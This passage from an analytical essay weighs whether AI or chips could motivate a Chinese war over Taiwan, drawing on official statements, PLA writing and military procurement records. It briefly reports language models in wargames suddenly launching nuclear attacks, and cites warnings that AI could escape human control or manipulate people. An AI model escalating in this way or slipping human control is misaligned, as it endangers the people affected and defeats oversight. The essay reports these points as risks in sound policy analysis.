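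The military's spokesmen are blunter. Zhang Xiaogang of the defence ministry also named separatism as the target, but he said that dealing with Taiwan's "independence" forces would be like "catching a turtle in a jar". The translation is by Taiwan Security Monitor (2026), a project at George Mason University.

### Purpose, benefit or talking point?

Chips come up when reporters ask the Taiwan Affairs Office about TSMC's factories in Arizona. When a reporter raised the company's difficulties there in October 2025, the spokeswoman Zhu Fenglian accused the DPP of "sacrificing" Taiwan's competitive industries for political gain. She then called for the two sides of the Strait to work together on AI and other advanced technologies, according to Xinhua's *Mainland spokesperson calls for cross-Strait joint efforts to resist external challenges* (2025). Her proposal is the most direct connection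 between Taiwan and AI in any of these official statements. It offered business cooperation and concerned AI in general, not AGI.

Two months later, Chen said that comments by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, about moving TSMC capacity overseas exposed the DPP's part in eroding the island's industrial foundations, according to Xinhua's *DPP authorities slammed for hollowing out Taiwan's industrial strengths* (2025).

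In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan were close to a deal that would cut American tariffs to 15% and commit TSMC to building at least five more plants in Arizona. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, a reporter asked China's Taiwan Affairs Office about fears in Taiwan that the company would become a "U.S. TSMC". It also reported that a week later the office's spokesman, Peng Qing'en, answered another question about TSMC's American investments by accusing Washington of putting its own interests first and threatening others with a "tariff big stick".

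In these exchanges Beijing mainly uses chips as a talking point against the DPP and the United States, appealing to many people's worry in Taiwan about losing their most valuable industry. It sometimes also presents technology as part of what Taiwan would gain from union. In April 2026 Chen said that union would give Taiwan's economy "new vitality" by combining the mainland's huge market with the island's strengths in science and technology, according to Reuters' *China again touts benefits of union with Taiwan, Taipei rebuffs* (2026). None of the spokespeople quoted here presents chips as a reason to use force.

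Still, the remarks show that Beijing considers Taiwan's chip industry worth having. If Beijing wanted the factories as a prize (role 1), it would object to production moving to Arizona and would be unlikely to say why. But it would make the same complaint without any such plan, to win over Taiwanese voters. The complaints are therefore weak evidence either way about a secret motive.

### The motives that analysts add

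Analysts usually cite four motives beyond the declared aims: the party's legitimacy, Taiwan's location, Xi's legacy and the fear of permanent separation.

Legitimacy matters because the party has tied its record to rejuvenation, and rejuvenation to Taiwan. The Department of War describes the party as highly sensitive to any domestic criticism that it is failing to defend Chinese interests, and says it regards political leaders outside its control, including Taiwan's, as a threat to its legitimacy and power. In the report Xi presented to the 2022 congress, the Chinese Communist Party (2022) called "political security" the "fundamental task" of national security. The term means, above all, the party's hold on power. Concern for legitimacy can also discourage a war, since a failed invasion would hurt the party far more than another decade of waiting.

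Taiwan also sits in the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan towards the Malay Peninsula. The Department of War thinks Beijing sees the chain as the "strategic center of gravity" for its regional goals. Bases on Taiwan would give Chinese ships and submarines direct access to the open Pacific, while a hostile force there could help confine them. Beijing partly admits to this motive in the white paper, which warns about another foreign occupation, a reference to Japan's 50-year rule of the island.

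Xi's legacy is the hardest of the four to document. Many analysts believe that he wants to be remembered as the leader who completed unification. The white paper's line that the two sides should not pass their political differences "from one generation to the next" offers some support for this. But the party's deadline for national rejuvenation is 2049, when Xi would be 96. If he wants the credit in his lifetime, he will probably have to act well before then, and nobody outside his circle knows whether he intends to.

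The fear of permanent separation has the firmest basis in the official texts. Two of the law's three conditions for force concern secession. In the white paper, the State Council accuses the DPP of "incremental independence" and of stripping Chinese culture out of Taiwanese life. If Beijing decided that unification was becoming harder each year, it would have a preventive motive for war unrelated to AI.

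Any of these could help explain a war even if AGI played no part, and the claim to Taiwan is much older than the technology. The State Council quotes Mao Zedong naming the liberation of Taiwan as a goal in May 1937, 50 years before Morris Chang founded TSMC. Beijing could have gained new reasons since then, but evidence that it badly wants Taiwan doesn't show that it wants the chips.

### What the 2027 goals require

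The year most often given for a Chinese attack on Taiwan is 2027. According to the Department of War, China's Central Military Commission set goals for that year at an internal meeting in late 2019, and the party announced them in October 2020. The public version calls for faster "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", the last of which means bringing AI into the armed forces. AI is therefore included in the goals as an instrument of war (role 4). China has not published the more important requirements for 2027.

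The Department associates the goals with three capabilities that the PLA wants to have:

- "Strategic decisive victory" probably means being able to win a war over Taiwan at an acceptable cost, even if the United States joins in.
- "Strategic counterbalance" means having enough nuclear and other strategic forces to deter or restrain the United States.
- "Strategic deterrence and control" means being able to keep other countries from joining the war or taking advantage of it.

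In its summary, the Department states without qualification that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but in the body of the report it attaches "likely" or "probably" to each interpretation. It says that as of 2024 China's leaders probably thought the PLA was improving but were still "unsure" that it could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

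Governments routinely prepare for wars they hope to avoid, so readiness for a war doesn't show that Beijing has decided to start one. Chinese media have linked the 2027 goals to bringing Taiwan's leaders to the negotiating table on Beijing's terms, which a credible threat of invasion might do without an invasion. If the PLA met every goal on time, Xi would have an option in 2028 that he lacks today, but he would still have to decide whether to use it.

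The Department thinks Beijing is considering four military options.

| Option | What the PLA would do | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion short of war | Combine cyberattacks or limited strikes with economic and political pressure | Taiwan's government negotiates unification |
| Firepower strikes | Hit air bases, radar, communications and leaders with missiles and aircraft | Taiwan loses its defences, its leadership or its will to resist |
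| Blockade | Cut off sea and air traffic for weeks or months, and possibly seize outlying islands | Taiwan negotiates or surrenders |
| Invasion | Land troops and build up forces ashore | The PLA takes enough of the island to force unification |

Each option is meant to end with Taiwan's government giving in or losing the island. The Department's account of them does not mention capturing chip factories or avoiding damage to them. The Department also believes that the PLA still prefers limited and clearly defined political aims, even in what Chinese strategists call a "national total war", which would mobilise the whole country. Control of Taiwan is such an aim. Stopping American AI development would be much harder to limit, because most of the laboratories and many of the data centres are in the United States.

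### American judgements of Beijing's intentions

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged in its annual threat assessment, published in March, that Beijing does not "currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has set no firm date for unification. It expected Beijing to spend 2026 trying to create the conditions for eventual unification without war. It also judged that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would be extremely difficult and could well fail, especially if the United States intervened.

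This is compatible with the Department of War's report, which describes what the PLA is supposed to be able to do rather than what China's leaders plan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does contradict a widespread interpretation of remarks by William Burns, a former CIA director, as meaning that China would invade in 2027.

Some specialists think the agencies are too relaxed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts considered the judgement on 2027 faulty, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the agencies understated China's Taiwan strategy. The assessment does not rule this out, since "currently" covers only the present and plans can change quickly once an army is ready. But an error about 2027 would concern the timing of a war and would not by itself change its purpose.

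Beijing also objected, but its complaint was about outside interference. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that Taiwan was China's internal affair, according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). A week later, Zhu repeated that resolving the Taiwan question was an "inevitable requirement" of national rejuvenation, according to Xinhua's *Beijing: Taiwan question brooks no external interference, US should act prudently* (2026).

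The U.S. Intelligence Community gives three examples of what Beijing would consider before using force: the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and actions, and whether the United States would intervene. It also thinks Beijing threatens force partly to counter what Beijing sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise. That suspicion could extend to chips, but the Intelligence Community does not say that it does. In the Taiwan section of its assessment, it mentions semiconductors only as something that a war might cut off from the United States and the world economy.

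The Department of War's report discusses China's shortage of AI chips at length, in a chapter on defence spending and technology. It lists at least five ways China is trying to get around the shortage. Chinese companies are getting more out of weaker chips, stockpiling components and buying restricted chips through intermediaries. China is also investing in its own factories, and its government institutions are trying to acquire foreign expertise and designs, sometimes illegally. In one case, Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip dies, the cut pieces of silicon that form the core of AI processors, from TSMC. The report does not include taking Taiwan among these five, though it devotes many pages to how China might do so.

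## What have Xi and the military's own writers said about AI and AGI in war?

Xi has repeatedly told the PLA to adopt AI, but none of his main published directives on the subject mentions AGI. The military's own writers often discuss AI, mostly as a way to find targets faster, advise commanders and run supply lines. A rare piece about AGI itself, from January 2025, warns of a surprise attack by an enemy that has AGI, but it does not suggest that China should fight to obtain AGI or to keep it from anyone else.

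### Orders from the top

"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for war in which AI and autonomous systems play a central part. Chinese strategists treat it as the third stage of a long modernization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers, and informatization connects them and turns what they detect into digital data. Intelligentization adds AI, which the PLA hopes will interpret that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

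The idea was in official policy by 2019, though at that point as a forecast rather than an order. *China’s National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a defence white paper from the State Council Information Office, said that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon", in the translation given in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. The technologies it emphasized most were AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, thought the phrase was notable because it hinted that Beijing saw a new form of war coming.

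In 2020 Xi set out these three stages as the PLA's path to a world-class military by mid-century. In his report to the 2022 Party Congress he called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces. In March 2025 he told the military's delegates to the legislature to speed up "new quality combat power". Wang and colleagues quote a major general who explained the phrase by saying that, to win future wars, China must use its economic growth to strengthen research in fields such as AI and big data.

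The 15th Five-Year Plan's only clause on AGI is outside the chapter on defence, though the plan would have been a natural place to give the PLA a goal involving AGI.

Xi's most recent major statement came on 30 July 2026, when he led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the PLA's information network, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". An official from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture. Translators at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, see the topics of such sessions as an indicator of the leadership's priorities. Military AI is clearly one of those priorities. Xinhua's English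 summary does not mention AGI or Taiwan.

Xi also said that combat capability remained both the ultimate objective and the test of modernization, which makes AI a means to that end. He said the purpose was to safeguard China's sovereignty, security and development interests, a stock phrase also used in the 2022 white paper on Taiwan. "Gradually" would be an odd word for him to choose if he thought a rival's AGI was about to change the balance of power.

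The Politburo held a separate meeting on the economy the same day. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the leaders called for carrying out the AI+ plan, developing an "intelligent economy" and improving the governance of AI. The Politburo therefore discussed AI for both the armed forces and the economy that day, but neither published account mentions AGI. The military summary also omits Xi's warning to the Shanghai conference that month that AI must always remain under human control.

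### An article about AGI

On 21 January 2025 the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces, devoted page 7 to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the College of Joint Operations of China's National Defense University, which answers to the CMC and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, the better known of the two, held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of his military decorations. By 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's training platform.

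The article was part of a series on intelligentized warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. It appeared on an inside page for military theory, which suggests that the editors thought it worth officers' time, but not that it announced policy.

Rong and Hu are writing specifically about AGI. They use the English letters throughout, and an editor's note defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But they use the term loosely, at one point calling large language models "a representative form of AGI", which would mean that AGI already exists.

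Rong and Hu conclude that in future operations "AGI must be treated as a priority". They argue that AGI would react faster and know more than any human being and, more importantly, would speed up science and technology. They are replying to people who think AI merely improves existing weapons and who compare it with cyber weapons, which many countries once expected to transform war but which turned out to be less important.

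That sentence is the closest these military texts come to a call to prioritise AGI. But it is two scholars' advice about how to fight, and they do not rank AGI against the state's other goals. Their English translator notes that the word they reject, "enabling" (赋能), comes from Chinese economic policy, and that the State Council put it in the AI+ plan eight months later. So if the scholars' view reached the leadership, it did not prevail in the government's main AI policy.

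Rong and Hu give a single sentence to the idea that AGI speeds up all research, and they don't draw the more dangerous conclusion it could support. If AGI does speed up all research, the first country to build it might pull ahead in every kind of weapon, and a rival that foresaw this would have a reason to act early.

Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent some of the miscalculations that lead to war, but they doubt that it would make war rarer or end it. Some scholars hope it will, by improving intelligence and predictions. They draw on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars happen because states misjudge each other's strength or will. Rong and Hu respond that some uncertainty will always remain and that not every war starts with a misjudgement. They add that AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable, and that nobody has experience of using it in battle. Good predictions could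 also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

They then argue that AGI would give each side an incentive to strike first. They expect it to favour the attacker, because fast swarms of autonomous weapons would be hard to stop, so the best defence would be to attack before the enemy does. Each side would know that the other has the same incentive, so measures that either took for its own safety would alarm the other and raise the risk of war. They add that AGI would be easier to use and spread than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that some countries would probably send immature AGI weapons into battle.

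This passage is the most relevant to the causes of war. Rong and Hu describe pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it fears that the enemy is about to. A preventive war over AGI would come earlier, before the enemy had AGI. Rong and Hu warn about the incentive to strike first rather than recommend acting on it. If they are right, AGI could affect when a war starts (role 3), but only after at least one side has built weapons around it.

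They ask whether AGI could become the "ultimate" deterrent, a force so terrible that nobody dares to use it, as with nuclear weapons when each side can destroy the other. They argue that AGI loses much of its power to deter if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving machines this authority makes human lives depend on something that lacks empathy. They also say that states would find it hard to assess an untested technology and could easily overestimate what the enemy has.

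As a warning, Rong and Hu cite wargames in which large language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They credit the research to Cornell University, but the translator traced it to researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and elsewhere. The translator also found that press reports had made the same mistake because Cornell hosts the website where the paper first appeared. The finding is accurate, but the misattribution suggests that Rong and Hu were working from news coverage.

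Rong and Hu's worries about control are much like those of Western researchers. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that there is no case of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. They also take up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that a machine with command of language would not need killer robots, because it could persuade people to pull the trigger. An AGI that shaped what people believed could weaken their will to fight, or turn it to someone else's ends. Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" to human values.

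They also think a bloodless war between machines would still be war, because one side would still be forcing its will on the other. For the same reason, they doubt that AGI can replace the commander or rewrite the theory of war, which also depends on practice. In their account, AGI transforms how countries fight, but people still decide the aims of the war.

Rong and Hu end the article by saying that in the coming period the PLA must learn to work with AGI and guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike". The Chinese word for the strike, 突袭, means a sudden military attack, not a technological breakthrough. So they fear an enemy that already has AGI and uses it as an instrument (role 4). They don't ask how to stop that enemy from getting AGI in the first place, as someone who wanted a war of denial (role 2) would. They also don't discuss Taiwan or name an adversary.

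The newspaper also does not seem to have thought that AGI was close. In an afterword, its editor, Ye Chaoyang, wrote that whenever people believe they are 90% of the way to strong AI, they find they may have barely passed 10%. The leadership may have thought differently.

The translator, writing in 2026, found no visible follow-up to the article. PLA writing on AI had moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the military use of DeepSeek's models. The translator still thinks it would be wrong to assume that China's top leaders never think about AGI strategically. That is fair, since Hu trained senior officers and may well have had readers close to the leadership. But if the leadership had taken up the article's argument, others in the same series might have been expected to develop it.

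### What other PLA writers discuss

Jaehwan Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, conducted the largest survey of the PLA Daily. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), he gathered more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, searched their full text for Chinese keywords, and worked mainly with about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

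| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Connect AI with data quality or training data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

The counts are rough. An article that mentions a drone can count towards the first row, and neither a person nor a trained classifier checked the categories. Lim says the counts show how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways, not what each article means.

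Much of the growth Lim emphasises in articles affirming the commander's authority follows the growth in coverage of AI. Such articles were equal to about 5% of the AI total in 2018 and about 6% in 2025. His evidence of consistency is more persuasive. Throughout the period, PLA authors treated AI as an assistant that sorts information and proposes options. They reserved the final decision for humans, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. One of them argued in 2018 that people would remain the "leading factor" however far AI advanced. By that standard, even AGI would be an instrument (role 4).

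PLA authors listed similar uses in about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. They expected AI to transform battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and "cognitive domain operations" (efforts to influence what people think). Some hoped it would let the PLA set the terms of a future conflict instead of reacting to them.

The writing that Wang and colleagues reviewed for RAND, an American research organisation, is more technical. They work at a centre on the geopolitics of AGI, so they had good reason to notice any interest in it. They read more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, from 16 academic journals and from news media including the PLA Daily. They relied on abstracts or summaries when a journal did not put its full text online.

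Most of this research concerned the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Wang and colleagues sort it into four areas:

- using AI at each step of the chain
- combining information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace
- coordinating groups of drones and other unmanned machines
- moving and processing the data that all of this needs

Researchers gave logistics much less attention, though official media covered it often. Wang and colleagues do not list AGI among the topics, either as a goal or as a worry.

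PLA authors openly discuss some of the obstacles to using AI in war. They complain that real combat data is scarce, that officers know too little about AI, and that AI systems can produce false information or trap commanders in "information cocoons", where they see only what the software shows them. One writer compared new equipment to a violin because how well it performs depends on the skill of its user.

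Some authors also fear American military AI, and that fear could be a step towards a war of denial (role 2). Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene in regional conflicts. They presumably meant the United States, whose intervention is what Beijing fears most in a war over Taiwan. But the studies Wang and colleagues found that respond to such fears are about defence, for example against enemy radar, drones and cyberattacks. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University also warned that an enemy might attack the computing centres and power plants behind military AI. The PLA could plan such attacks too, but they would be a tactic in a war rather than its purpose.

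Wang and colleagues were struck by how little PLA writers said about escalation, AI acting outside human control, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The PLA writers might be uninterested in these topics, discuss them only in classified journals, or leave them to civilian experts.

The choice of journals probably explains part of the gap, since Tactical Missile Technology and Communication Countermeasures are unlikely to publish essays on escalation. The 2023 PLA Daily articles did list loss of human control and unintended escalation among AI's risks. Rong and Hu covered both in January 2025, within the period that Wang and colleagues studied. So at least some military thinkers know these dangers well, even if the engineers seldom write about them.

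The PLA's hopes for AI also bear somewhat on timing (role 3). Wang and colleagues think that the PLA sees AI as a rare chance to leapfrog the United States, and they quote a Chinese military professor who expects AI to create "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. An army that expects its position to improve in this way has a reason to wait, which is the opposite of the preventive motive.

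### Do the purges explain the turn to AI?

Lim's larger argument is about Xi. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Lim thinks they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. The legislature stripped both men of their state posts on 28 August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

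The purge went far beyond the CMC. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted 176 PLA leadership posts. Since 2022, 101 officers in those posts had lost their jobs or gone missing, affecting about 52% of the posts.

Lim thinks these purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders. In Lim's view, Xi removes them and hopes machines will make up for the loss. Lim builds on a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who inferred from procurement requests that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

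Some evidence supports this. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Software that advises commanders would be an obvious remedy, and Wang and colleagues name it as a use to watch for. In July 2026, Xi also called for an intelligent military system, a deeper fight against corruption and an army that always obeys the party, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). But any general speech on the PLA that year would have covered these subjects together.

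Events since August have supported one part of the argument. Lim wrote that one full meeting of the party's Central Committee could refill the CMC, and that Xi's failure to do so suggested he could live with the vacancies. The committee met from 26 to 29 October, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). It left the CMC with a single general, ABC News reported. This shows that Xi tolerates the vacancies, but not that he expects AI to fill them.

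The purges also have simpler explanations, none of which involves AI. In the CSIS collection, John Culver of the Brookings Institution compares them with the upheaval in the PLA after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and thinks Xi wants an army that will obey the party in any future unrest. Fravel thinks the number of officers involved points to dissatisfaction with their performance. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University dismisses corruption as a pretext. He thinks Xi saw Zhang Youxia as either a political threat or a man who had failed to deliver what Xi wanted, and doubts that the difference matters much. *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders 2026) concentrates on how much independence Xi allows the PLA in military matters.

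The PLA's turn to AI can be explained without the purges. Most armies that want AI have not had half of their leadership posts purged, and Wang and colleagues find that the PLA's interests in AI do not differ much from those of other armed forces. The government was also predicting intelligentized warfare in 2019, before the current wave of purges began. That timing doesn't refute Lim, because Xi had also purged senior officers in his first years in power and may have distrusted them all along.

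Lim's evidence from the PLA Daily fits poorly with his thesis. He finds almost no support there for replacing commanders with AI, and concludes that Xi is imposing the change on an unwilling institution. But the newspaper belongs to the CMC, which Xi controls. If Xi wanted officers to accept the authority of machines, he could have the newspaper publish articles in favor of it. It keeps printing the opposite view, which suggests that he agrees with that view, or at least doesn't object.

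Xi also seems to be looking for new commanders as well as new software. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August 2026 newly promoted full generals had taken over some key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. Joel Wuthnow expects the next generation to be better educated and more at ease with technology. Christopher Nye disagreed in War on the Rocks in April, arguing that the PLA depends on informal networks that the purges have destroyed. AI is not yet ready to take the officers' place. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications, and no concrete results, on using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

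Lim's argument is easier to accept in a more modest form, that the purges have made AI advice both more attractive to Xi and less reliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. If the PLA then feeds their reports into software that advises commanders, the software will repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. The CMC seems to know that the reports are a problem, since it warned against "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary rules of late 2025. Lim found 24 articles in the PLA Daily that used the term for data fabrication in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. He found none that connected pressure on officers with the data behind military AI, though such an article might be impossible to publish. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, would be much less affected.

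The purges probably make a large war less likely for now. Bonny Lin of CSIS notes that in 2024 the PLA began big exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of a perceived provocation, while in 2025 it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another. She acknowledges that the delays may have had political causes. If China's leaders had expected to fight soon, over AGI or anything else, they would have had a strong reason to keep their experienced commanders.

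The longer-term danger is overconfidence. Christensen worries that new generals will pass only good news up to Xi, and Rong and Hu feared that a machine's impressive predictions would encourage leaders to gamble. Together, flattering reports and software trained on them could persuade Xi that an invasion would succeed when it would not. He might then start a war he would otherwise have avoided, but its aim would still be to take Taiwan.

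## How is the Chinese military preparing to use AI against Taiwan?

The PLA is trying to buy or develop AI for almost every part of a war over Taiwan, from finding targets to spreading propaganda. But most of the public evidence doesn't mention Taiwan, and little of it shows whether a system works or even exists. The most detailed plan for attacking the island comes from a company's promotional video.

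In the table, "by inference" means that nobody named Taiwan but the capability would matter more there than in most other wars.

| Evidence | Type | Connection to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek for a cyber training range | PLA purchase request | None |
| Servers for a command system | PLA purchase request | None |
| Technology to detect American ships and submarines | PLA purchase requests | By inference |
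| Deepfakes and "psychological attack" systems | PLA purchase requests | By inference |
| Rapid comparison of battle scenarios | University research | None |
| Drones that jam Starlink | Simulation | By name |
| "Smart deterrence" | Civilian scholar's article | By name |
| Planning system for air strikes | System shown in public | By inference |
| 48-hour blockade plan | Company video | By name |
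| AI-assisted cyberattacks, July 2026 | Real attack | Taiwan was the target, but the attacker is unconfirmed |

### What the PLA is asking to buy

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China revealed the latest procurement records in a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese AI models. Their Republican chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work, which gave them a reason to emphasise links to the PLA. But much of their evidence comes from the PLA's own purchasing records.

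In a notice of 10 July, the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The PLA wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

A PLA unit in Anhui province had asked for the same two functions, in the same words, in March 2025. McFaul and Bresnick quote that earlier notice in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Perhaps several units want such a range, or perhaps the PLA was still looking for one 16 months later, in which case it wants much more than it has received. Anhui is in the area of the Eastern Theatre Command, which would lead a war over Taiwan, but so is much of eastern China, so the unit's location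 is too weak a link to support an inference about Taiwan.

The committees also found PLA requests that would serve any modern army. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support both DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. In May it asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese model families on an internal network with no internet access, to help write software and build AI agents. A notice in July concerned medical records. Of these, the command system would matter most in a war over Taiwan, but the PLA would want one for any war.

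The committees' most striking claim is less well supported. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible but not corroborated well enough to be firm. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and the visitors might have been customers with technical questions rather than partners in developing cyberweapons.

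The bureau had an obvious reason to be interested in Zhipu. The chairmen's foreword cites an American AI developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws without human help. But Zhipu lets anyone download that model, so the PLA could run it without meeting the company.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives a much broader picture of what the PLA wants. The three researchers work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and their research is the basis for the claim that China's leaders want AI to make up for weak officers. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large share of them and checked the relevant ones against the Chinese.

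The requests fit the way the PLA expects to fight. Its main theory of war, "system destruction warfare", is that an army should paralyse its enemy by striking what holds the enemy's forces together, such as communications, sensors and command posts. The PLA wants AI to help find these targets and guide attacks on them, so it asks for software that can combine intelligence from many sources, match it to a target's location and pass it to weapons quickly. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over more than 200 miles. That is roughly twice the width of the Taiwan Strait, but the same system would be just as useful over the South China Sea.

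The requests that most strongly suggest a connection to Taiwan are about the United States. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, and others for ways to counter American satellites. The two navies are most likely to fight near Taiwan, and American submarines would be among the forces the PLA would find hardest to keep away. This is strong evidence of a link to Taiwan, although a clash in the South China Sea would create the same need.

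The PLA has also asked for software that can predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. At least one request was for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". Such software could influence decisions before a war as well as during one. Probasco and colleagues warn that it could disrupt the usual ways of managing a crisis. For example, an American president who made a public statement to calm a dispute over Taiwan might not know whether a person or a program would interpret it for China's commanders.

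Most of these projects were small, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count the requests by task, so their study can't be used to tell whether the PLA cares more about submarines than, for example, recognising faces at the gates of its bases. The original notices are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check the quotations.

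The PLA advertises publicly partly to attract companies that have not worked with it before. Such companies already play a substantial role, though state-owned firms still lead, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. The most sensitive projects presumably go to trusted suppliers under classified contracts, so the public notices could omit the PLA's best systems. They could also exaggerate what the PLA has, since many may never produce a working system.

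### DeepSeek and American chips

The PLA has recently started seeking commercial language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. That is very few for a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day, or more than four million in six months. In a review the same month, Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek and only one mentioning Qwen. By May 2026 the PLA was asking for Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models as well as DeepSeek, so it no longer seems to depend on one supplier.

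The PLA has sought AI for a wide range of tasks. McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice concerned commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third concerned "psychological attack" and propaganda. The quoted passages do not mention Taiwan, though flight paths and drones would both matter in a conflict there.

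The PLA has also tried to get American chips, including some that Washington bans it from buying. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. A year earlier, a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick say they have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware, but they cannot tell how much of it the PLA uses. Reuters could not determine whether Chinese researchers had acquired their Nvidia chips before the export controls took effect.

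These requests show that the PLA finds American chips useful, but not that it lacks the chips it needs for a war. Nvidia told Reuters that China has more than enough of its own chips for every military purpose, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it wants to sell more chips to China. Even so, a laboratory that wants 16 chips for a sensor model needs few enough that smugglers could supply them.

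### What Chinese researchers are studying

Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents showed Chinese military bodies trying to use AI to help drones recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that hunt small, slow aircraft, including other drones. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products it found, and it reported no document that named Taiwan.

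Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if it is true, running a simulation quickly is easier than getting its assumptions right. If the system assumes that Taiwan's missile crews will stay where they were last week, all 10,000 assessments could be wrong.

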